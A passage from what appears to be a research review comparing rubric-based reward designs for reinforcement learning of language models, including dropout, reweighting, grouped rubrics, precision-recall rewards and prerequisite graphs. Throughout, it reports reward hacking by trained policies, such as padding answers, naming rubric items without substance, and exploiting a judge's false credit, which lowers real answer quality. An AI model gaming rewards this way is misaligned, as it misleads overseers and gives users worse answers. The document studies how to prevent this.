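| Model | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

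Dropout mostly affected the decline after the peak. The 8B model's peak in medicine was between 30.9% and 31.5% in all three runs, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have seen little difference. The decline was still large in science, where the 8B model fell 16.4 points from its peak even with half of the items dropped.

The medical gains may be due to chance. The researchers trained the 4B model twice with half of the rubric items dropped, and the two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. The first is 3.0 points above the run with full rubrics, and the second is 0.1 below it. The 8B model's science gains of 6 to 7 points are about twice the 3.1-point difference between those two runs, and they appeared at both dropout rates.

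The results suggest that dropout does more than slow training down. In medicine, when GPT-4o-mini was wrongly crediting 40% of the items, the stronger judge scored the policy trained on full rubrics at 28.5% and the policy trained with 50% dropout at 31.3%. The advantage also lasted when training was extended to two full passes through the data.

The gains were largest on items that require substantive content. In science, dropping half of the items raised the share of items requiring a comparison that the 8B model met at step 600 from 41.9% to 55.9%. The share rose from 52.4% to 64.8% for items about limitations, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% for items requiring an example. In medicine, the gain was 3.9 points on clinical items and 0.5 on communication items. Late in the science run with full rubrics, every answer reached the maximum length, and many consisted largely of repeated headings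 and placeholder lists.

### Why random weights could help

Since the average incentive barely changes, the benefit has to come from the randomness itself or from how GRPO handles it. Suppose dropout removes each item independently with probability $f$. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies an answer's average advantage by $1-f$ and gives it a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

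where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on item $k$ and the group's average verdict. An answer that is ahead because of one heavy item gets a noisier signal than one that is ahead by a little on many. The researchers suggest that this slows the learning of shortcuts aimed at a single item, but they present it as intuition and not an established mechanism.

Dropout should also even out the influence of items, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two uncorrelated items vary equally and have weights of 3 and 1, the first has three times the influence on the update when both are present. If each step keeps only one of them, the division scales whichever remains to the same size, so over time the two have equal influence. The effect should be much smaller in a rubric of thirty items.

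The effect of dropout on the reward also depends on how strongly the items correlate. The researchers measured this effect late in training for the 8B science policies, on sixteen answers to each of eight questions. Dropping half of the items removed only 20% of the variance in the reward, so the reduced reward correlated 0.89 with the full one. With seven or eight equally weighted items, that implies an average correlation of about 0.3 between verdicts, or more if some items never varied. Without a measurement from early in the same runs, we can't tell whether training strengthened or weakened the correlations. False credit from GPT-4o-mini could also have raised the average correlation.

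Another version, block dropout, removes items with similar wording together. If three items repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of dropping out independently, all three disappear in only one step out of eight, and the policy is still rewarded for that behavior in the other seven. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement in half of the steps. In the reported comparisons, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in both subjects and at all three model sizes. The largest gain, for the 4B model in medicine, comes from comparing only the second run of each method. The two block runs scored 25.1% and 25.9%, both below the better independent run.

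### Favoring the items that vary

A different approach is to give more weight to items that currently separate a policy's answers. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, began by sampling groups of answers to 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and their own set of questions about images. Of the items, 17% to 26% were met by every answer in a group, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. These items can't affect a GRPO update, yet they had 45% to 51% of the weight. The human weights were almost unrelated to how much an item's score varied.

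Their method, POW3R, multiplies each human weight by a factor that depends on $g_j$, the standard deviation of the verdicts on item $j$ within the group:

$$\hat\alpha_j=\text{clip}\left((1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\ \alpha_{\min},\ \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the weighted average of the standard deviations in the item's category, such as visual reasoning or style, and "clip" keeps the factor between the two limits. By default, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the limits are 0.67 and 1.5. If a category has three equally weighted items, and of sixteen answers, eight meet the first, one meets the second and none meets the third, the items' factors are 1.5, 0.99 and 0.67, respectively. POW3R smooths the factors over time and rescales the weights so that each category keeps its share of the total.

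Tyagi and colleagues report that this widens the spread of rewards within a group by 25% to 37%. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a wider spread does not by itself produce a larger update. The method can only work by breaking ties or changing the relative influence of the items that vary. In the example, it favors the item that half the answers meet over the item that only one meets, even though the policy may most need to learn the rarer one.

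POW3R beat other rewards, including the ordinary weighted sum, in 24 of 30 comparisons, with three runs averaged for each setting. It also reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The comparisons used scores and completion rates on rubrics of the same kind as in training. Yazdani and colleagues tested POW3R on four datasets with Qwen3.5-4B and found an average score about 0.9 points above the ordinary weighted sum. DIVA, another method that favors items with high variance, scored about 0.7 points below the weighted sum. Each of their results is from a single run.

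In *Rubric Dropout*, POW3R did worse than the ordinary sum. It averaged 27.0% from step 400 to step 600, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary sum, and was behind at every checkpoint in that period. The researchers suggest that verdicts vary most on items the policy is learning to exploit, so POW3R adds pressure on the same items where the judge is being fooled.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 1.2-point gap is much smaller than the 3.1-point gap between the two identical dropout runs, and the peaks were nearly the same, at 31.0% and 31.2%. The researchers also had to change the method. RubricHub's items have no categories, so the factors shifted weight across the whole rubric, and the researchers left out the smoothing.

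Differences between judges could explain why POW3R helped in some studies but not in this one. Verdicts may vary because the answers differ or because the judge is inconsistent, and POW3R rewards both. Yazdani and colleagues used GPT-5.5, whose repeated verdicts on the same answer differed from the consensus only 1.27% of the time. *RAR^2* (2026) describes a method that judges each item several times and drops those with unreliable verdicts, and reports consistent gains on three benchmarks. But repeated judging would not catch a mistake that the judge makes every time, which is the main problem with GPT-4o-mini's false credit.

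### Why the studies disagree

The choice of final judge probably explains a good deal. In *Rubric Dropout*, both judges graded the 8B policies' answers at step 600, and the table shows the percentage of items each judge credited.

| Training rubric | Science, GPT-4o-mini | Science, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | Medicine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.5 | 46.0 | 87.7 | 48.7 |
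| 30% dropped | 88.3 | 51.5 | 88.8 | 51.5 |
| 50% dropped | 88.3 | 53.4 | 87.1 | 52.3 |

The three science policies are almost equally good when GPT-4o-mini judges them, with the one trained on full rubrics slightly ahead. When the stronger judge evaluates them, that policy trails the other two by 5.5 and 7.4 points. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both training and the main evaluation. If they also used it to compare weights, they may have found little difference only because this judge could not detect one. This objection does not apply to the agent experiment, so its small differences are better evidence that moderate reweighting can be harmless.

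Training length matters too, since the dropout runs separated mainly after their peaks. Gunjal and colleagues trained for 300 steps, and the agent experiment works out at about 220. However, step counts are a poor measure of optimization pressure here, because those two studies used learning rates five and eight times the one in *Rubric Dropout*. KL distance from the starting model would be a fairer measure, but none of these comparisons holds it fixed.

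The larger gains in Yang and colleagues' experiment may come from the kind of rubric it used. An ordinary chat request often has one or two requirements that decide whether the answer is useful, and a machine-written rubric can add items about tone, headings and general clarity. With equal weights, a policy can then earn most of the points without doing what the user asked. Shen and colleagues similarly found that weights mattered more for ranking when the items were worse. The agent rubrics, by contrast, group their items into four parts, so adding items to one part does not increase its share of the reward.

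The studies do not divide neatly by how much they changed the weights. POW3R's limits keep the ratio between any two items' weights within a factor of 2.2 of the ratio under the human weights. If the items are uncorrelated, the old and new rewards therefore correlate at 0.92 or higher, about as closely as the two rewards that Gunjal and colleagues compared. Pairwise weighting can change the weights a little or a lot, depending on the ratio used in each comparison. For eleven items in a strict order of importance, a ratio of 2 makes the top item worth 3.5 times the bottom one, and the resulting reward correlates at 0.93 with an equally weighted reward if the items are uncorrelated and vary equally. A ratio of 5 makes the top item worth 19 times the bottom one and lowers the correlation to 0.76. Yang and colleagues do not report which ratio they used for training, so their result could reflect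 either a large change in the weights or a small change with a surprisingly large effect.

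## Training experiments that change how item scores are combined

Nearly all the rewards in those experiments add up the item scores, so an answer that fails one item can make up the points on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that policies exploit this compensation between items, and that changing the weights does not stop them. *GDPO* (2026) reports a similar problem in training with several rewards at once. When one goal is much easier than another, a model often optimizes the easy one whatever the weights. Rewarding the easy goal only in answers that also achieve the hard one worked better than giving the hard one more weight. With this condition in place, the weights also had more of their intended effect.

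### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with three runs per reward, and scored each policy on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score on conversation-specific items. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus items, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training used neither set, but the coverage items are much more like the training rubrics.

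Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In one case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus items, one of which rules out a referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The researchers then varied the reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
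|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same items, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
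| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

The reweighted version tripled the weight of critical items, removed formatting items and duplicates, and turned items about needless tests into penalties. In the grouped version, the judge reads several of the original items together and passes the group only if all of them hold. The holistic score is a single rating of the answer against the whole rubric, the method that did best for Gunjal and colleagues. In ProRubric, the paper's own method, a language model sorts a rubric's 20 to 30 items into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph. It also adds a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group whatever else the answer contains.

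Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar. It scored 62.5 without training, 29.5 with the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the holistic score. In the last six rows of the table, no item earns points by itself. The differences among those rows are mostly within the spread between runs, so the experiment is not evidence for preferring joint satisfaction to a holistic rating.

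All of these rewards left appropriateness far below the untrained model's. In a second set of runs, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. Under ProRubric, it was 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 at the end. Training the model instead to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but the model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam.

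### What joint satisfaction pays for

In the formula for ProRubric's reward, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $I_k$ is the set of items in group $k$:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

The product is 1 only if the answer complies with every item in the group. Suppose the policy meets each item independently, with probability $p_i$. A small increase in $p_i$ then raises the expected reward at the rate

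$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

Under a weighted sum, the rate is the item's share of the total weight, no matter how the policy does on the other items. The table compares the two for the three positive items in the hemophilia case, worth 10, 8 and 7 points, assuming they form a single group. The frequencies are made up.

| Item | How often the policy meets it | Rate under the weighted sum | Rate under joint satisfaction |
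|---|---|---|---|
| Call for help | 90% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Specific dose | 10% | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Fluids | 90% | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Joint satisfaction moves the incentive to whichever item is keeping the group from being satisfied. It also makes the weights within a group irrelevant, so the last column would be the same if the three items were worth 1, 1 and 23 points.

The judge reads the whole group of items and returns one verdict, rather than a program multiplying separate item verdicts. Grouping therefore changes the judge's task as well as the arithmetic. A judge that considers eight items together may form an overall impression, which would explain why grouping and holistic rating gave such similar results. Multiplying separate verdicts would isolate the effect of the arithmetic.

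Before any training, the researchers also edited the model's answers to 300 clinical prompts and measured how much each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same items, grouped | Holistic score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name something on the rubric without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Satisfy an item in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
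| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Inserting a name into an answer raises its score a lot under the weighted sum, but not when the same items are grouped. Deleting the key advice lowers the score only slightly under any of these rewards, and grouping does not make the drop larger. This does not fit well with the idea that grouping works by making a missed critical item impossible to offset. Perhaps many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group that contained the advice, so deleting it could not lower that group's score further. On this evidence, grouping helps mainly because it rewards additions less.

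### Controls for length, KL penalty and judge

The weighted sum made answers about four times as long, but length alone cannot explain the differences between rewards. Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% but barely changed appropriateness, and ProRubric's answers were both longer than these shortened answers and more appropriate. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the control is incomplete. In a separate test that limited both policies to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared the answers blind and chose ProRubric's in 83% of the medical pairs it could decide.

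A KL penalty protected appropriateness, but at some cost in coverage.

| Penalty strength β | Appropriateness, weighted sum | Coverage, weighted sum | Appropriateness, ProRubric | Coverage, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

Under the strongest penalty, policies trained on the two rewards had equal coverage and differed by only 4.3 points in appropriateness, less than the gap of at least 5 that the researchers had predicted before the test. A small gap makes sense because two policies that both stay close to the starting model cannot differ much. At a penalty of 0.01, ProRubric scored much higher on appropriateness and also had higher coverage.

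DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the scoring for both measures and had also written ProRubric's groups. When a different model wrote the groups, appropriateness changed by less than two points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians' verdicts on the consensus items was 0.62 on balanced F1, close to the average physician's 0.65. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores but ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. It scored the grouped original items slightly higher than ProRubric, at 22.4 to 20.3.

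Both judges also compared answers without seeing any rubric. One chose the untrained model's answer over the weighted-sum policy's in 66% of decided medical pairs, and the other did so in 94%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer over the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in only a fifth.

### How much the reweighting result proves

The new weights were a large change, tripling the weight of 13.5% of the items and setting 18.5% to zero. If the original weights were equal and the items were uncorrelated, the old and new rewards would correlate at about 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the importance labels that Gunjal and colleagues tested. Yet the two policies were within a point of each other on both measures. By that standard the flat maximum survived training, but both policies scored less than half as high on appropriateness as the starting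 model.

The reweighting tripled the weight on critical training items, but the damage was measured on separate consensus items. A training item might require a list of urgent warning signs, while a consensus item assesses whether the referral is clear. A long answer can include the list and still make the referral hard to find, and more weight on the list doesn't fix that. It would help to know how often each policy met the critical training items. The researchers tried only one reweighting, so other weights might work.

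Another run in the same paper suggests that training on a weighted sum can improve appropriateness when the rubric includes an item for it. The researchers added one fixed item to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, depending on the rubric. With the points still added up, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as high as with grouping, and coverage rose to 33.7. Adding the item to ProRubric gave 43.1, and adding it to the holistic score gave 44.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not count the item as part of its method because it covers nearly the same thing as the consensus items. That is reasonable, but the run still shows that part of the loss came from a gap in the rubrics.

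Yazdani and colleagues propose Rubric Response Theory as a different replacement for summed points. It treats each verdict as evidence about a single underlying quality and gives more weight to items whose verdicts separate good answers from bad ones more sharply. In such a model, the verdicts affect the estimate of quality only through a weighted sum, so the method is another way to choose weights. It beat ordinary GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder medical and science items.

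### Science, dialogue and writing

For other subjects, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured appropriateness with four general items, which cover whether the answer deals with the main request first, adapts to the user, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how training changed this score and how much two edits change the weighted sum.

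| Subject | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In dialogue, grouping the original items worked about as well as ProRubric. In science, grouping the items, rating them as a whole, or rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the wording of the items mattered as well as how their scores were combined. Science items often require a derivation, and merely naming something earned no credit, though correct material that nobody had asked for still did.

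The judges disagreed about whether training made the science answers worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 1% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have favored the trained model's answers because they were more complete, despite their length.

The paper's explanation does not easily account for the results on writing. The writing rubrics give almost as much credit for added substance as the medical ones do, and the points are added up in the same way, yet appropriateness rose by 16 points. The researchers do not settle on a reason. Joint satisfaction also works less well where breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which rewards thorough coverage of the literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum 62.9. Across seven benchmarks, ProRubric averaged 1.3 points more than the weighted sum with the 4B model,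 with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.4.

### Coverage and precision

A weighted sum of mostly positive items measures how much of the required content an answer includes, but not how much else it includes. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, call the first quantity recall and add a second one, precision, which is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Their reward, FORK, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

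$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

With $\beta=1$ this is the harmonic mean, and a larger $\beta$ gives recall more influence. The harmonic mean favors answers whose recall and precision are similar. An answer with a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 0.80 gets 0.32, while one with a recall of 0.45 and a precision of 0.50 gets 0.47. An ordinary average would put the first answer slightly ahead.

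A language model decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to rubric items. Each item has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so three sentences that repeat the same point get a third of a unit each. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the model sets for each answer.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the policies. The win rates are against the untrained model, and all figures except length are percentages.

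| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length in characters | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 | – |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 | 7.1 |
| Sum, more weight on prohibitions | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 | 6.3 |
| Sum, two general items added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 | 18.5 |
| Sum, items added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 | 22.1 |
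| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 | 71.6 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 | 74.1 |
| FORK, necessity judged directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 4,312 | 63.4 |
| FORK, precision items written before training | 38.0 | 35.1 | 20.7 | 6,748 | 32.6 |
| FORK, precision items written during training | 36.8 | 39.3 | 14.3 | 6,699 | 14.0 |

The third row is close to an experiment that Mahmoud and colleagues suggested but did not run. A language model picked out the items that forbid something and raised their weights. This had little effect on precision or length, and the win rate rose on one test and fell slightly on the other. Prohibitions in a rubric usually name particular errors, so giving them more weight does little to discourage padding. Changing the weights failed to fix the weighted sum both here and in the experiment that reweighted critical items.

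The two general items required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They also had little effect on length, perhaps because hardly any long answer meets them, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. Precision, by contrast, rises a little each time the policy leaves out a useless sentence.

One comparison used the ordinary average of recall and precision instead of the harmonic mean, which separates the effect of measuring precision from the effect of how the scores are combined. It gave 55.3% precision and 26.2% recall. The policy made up for low recall with high precision, as the average still allowed, but it did not go back to padding. The precision measure therefore seems to account for the more focused answers, while the harmonic mean kept recall from falling too far. An average that gave recall more weight might have done the same. With $\beta=1.25$,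 FORK reached 49.0% precision and 35.8% recall, the same recall as the weighted sum.

FORK's win rates are partly due to the judge's instructions, which penalize padding and errors, as FORK does. A judge with different instructions still preferred FORK to the untrained model in 85% of cases on RubricHub and 89% on HealthBench. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 gave FORK's answers 5.20 overall, the untrained model's 4.94 and the weighted sum's 3.29. The policy trained with the weighted sum failed in an extreme way here. In a sample answer about allergies, it repeatedly signs off and then starts answering again.

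FORK's lead was smaller in science, where its win rate was 61.5% against 38.6% for the weighted sum. On ResearchQA its win rate was 67.1% against 16.1%, but its recall was 5.5 points lower.

### Credit that depends on another item

Some items deserve credit only if the answer also meets another one. Citing evidence is worth little if the facts are wrong, and an answer that gives no medical advice should not lose points for a missing disclaimer. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, build these links into the reward. Their method, GEAR, draws up a graph of prerequisites for each rubric before training. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for item $i$, between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

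$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\left(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where the product runs over the item's prerequisites $j$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives when prerequisite $j$ fails. Lv and colleagues set it by hand to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether the item applies at all. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 for the dose in the hemophilia case, but only 0.3 for recognizing that the usual treatment has failed. If that is a strong prerequisite, the dose counts as $0.9\times(0.3+0.7\times0.2)$, or 0.40. The reward is then the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

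They trained two models with GRPO, three times per reward. The table gives average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate: no credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, prerequisites written into the items | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the prerequisites into the items while keeping the weighted sum gave more than half of GEAR's gain. The choice of links also mattered, since a graph with randomly rearranged links did slightly worse on HealthBench than no graph.

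On HealthBench's own weighted sum, policies trained with GEAR scored 61.5, while those trained on the plain sum scored 55.2. Training on a modified score therefore worked better than training on the kind of score the test uses. One possible reason is that the small training judge, Qwen3-8B, gave a lot of false credit and GEAR removed some of it.

GEAR also resembles a change of weights. Even when the judge considered the prerequisites met, dependent items kept only 27% of their credit (65% in a sample labeled by people). This shifts influence toward basic items, so a plain sum with lower weights on the dependent items might also produce some of the gain. Human raters compared 250 pairs of answers and preferred GEAR's answer over the weighted sum's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties. They judged how well the answers fit the rubric, and were not experts checking facts.

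In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a hard gate when training models to answer questions about images. An answer gets no reward if it fails any essential item or only partly meets two. Their system scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than training on final answers alone, but it also changed several other things. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards search agents for meeting rubric items only if their final answer is correct. When few attempts in a group succeed, rewarding rubric items in every attempt can give wrong ones a positive advantage.

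### Sparser signals and new arbitrary choices

One objection to requiring joint satisfaction is that it gives the policy less to learn from. Suppose a policy meets each of several items half the time, independently. About 90% of groups of eight answers contain both successes and failures if the reward requires two items together, but only 22% do if it requires five. The remaining groups produce no update. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found that a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer left most groups without a useful signal, while a summed rubric gave steady progress. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) notes that all-or-nothing rewards and rewards based on the share of requirements met both have drawbacks in training.

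The ProRubric experiments support part of this objection. With a single group, all the answers in a sampled set received the same reward about two thirds of the time, and coverage was 1.5 points lower than with two to five groups. But every version with several groups had higher coverage than the weighted sum, so these versions did not learn less overall.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, even found an advantage for the sparsest reward, which is all-or-nothing. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and tested how often it satisfied every item. The model scored 51.4% before training, 53.6% when rewarded for the share of items met, and 58.1% with the all-or-nothing reward. The test is also all-or-nothing, which favors that reward. The model already met every item about half the time before training, so most groups probably contained some successes. They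 report 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the three category scores they give for it average 52.8%, which is lower than either reward alone. The mix's position between the two rewards may therefore be an error in the table.

Judging errors are a bigger problem when an answer must meet every item than when item scores are summed. If a judge recognizes a met item 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would pass an answer that meets all five items only 59% of the time. This may be why the hard gate did worse than the weighted sum in the experiments by Lv and colleagues, while the softer version did better.

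Yes-or-no verdicts lose information even when item scores are simply added. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored groups of answers using a judge's confidence in each item, and this put 75.3% of the groups in exactly the right order. Yes-or-no verdicts did so for only 31.4%, because many answers tied. But with confidence scores, an item on which the judge is very confident counts for more than its weight suggests. Correcting for this lowered the figure to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in items the judge found hard. Fan and colleagues instead cap how far any one item can separate two answers, which limits how much a high score on one item can make up for low scores on others, without requiring an answer to satisfy the items jointly.

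These methods also replace one set of judgment calls with another, since someone has to choose how many groups to form, how much credit an answer keeps after failing a prerequisite, or how to balance precision against recall. Grouping items also doesn't eliminate weights. In a ProRubric example about a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the 32 original items became four groups: emergency recognition with 59 points, possible causes with 118, expected tests with 36 and clear communication with 20. Possible causes count twice as much as emergency recognition because their items had more points in total. An answer that fails on emergency recognition and passes everything else still gets 75% of the reward. None of these experiments varied the group weights.
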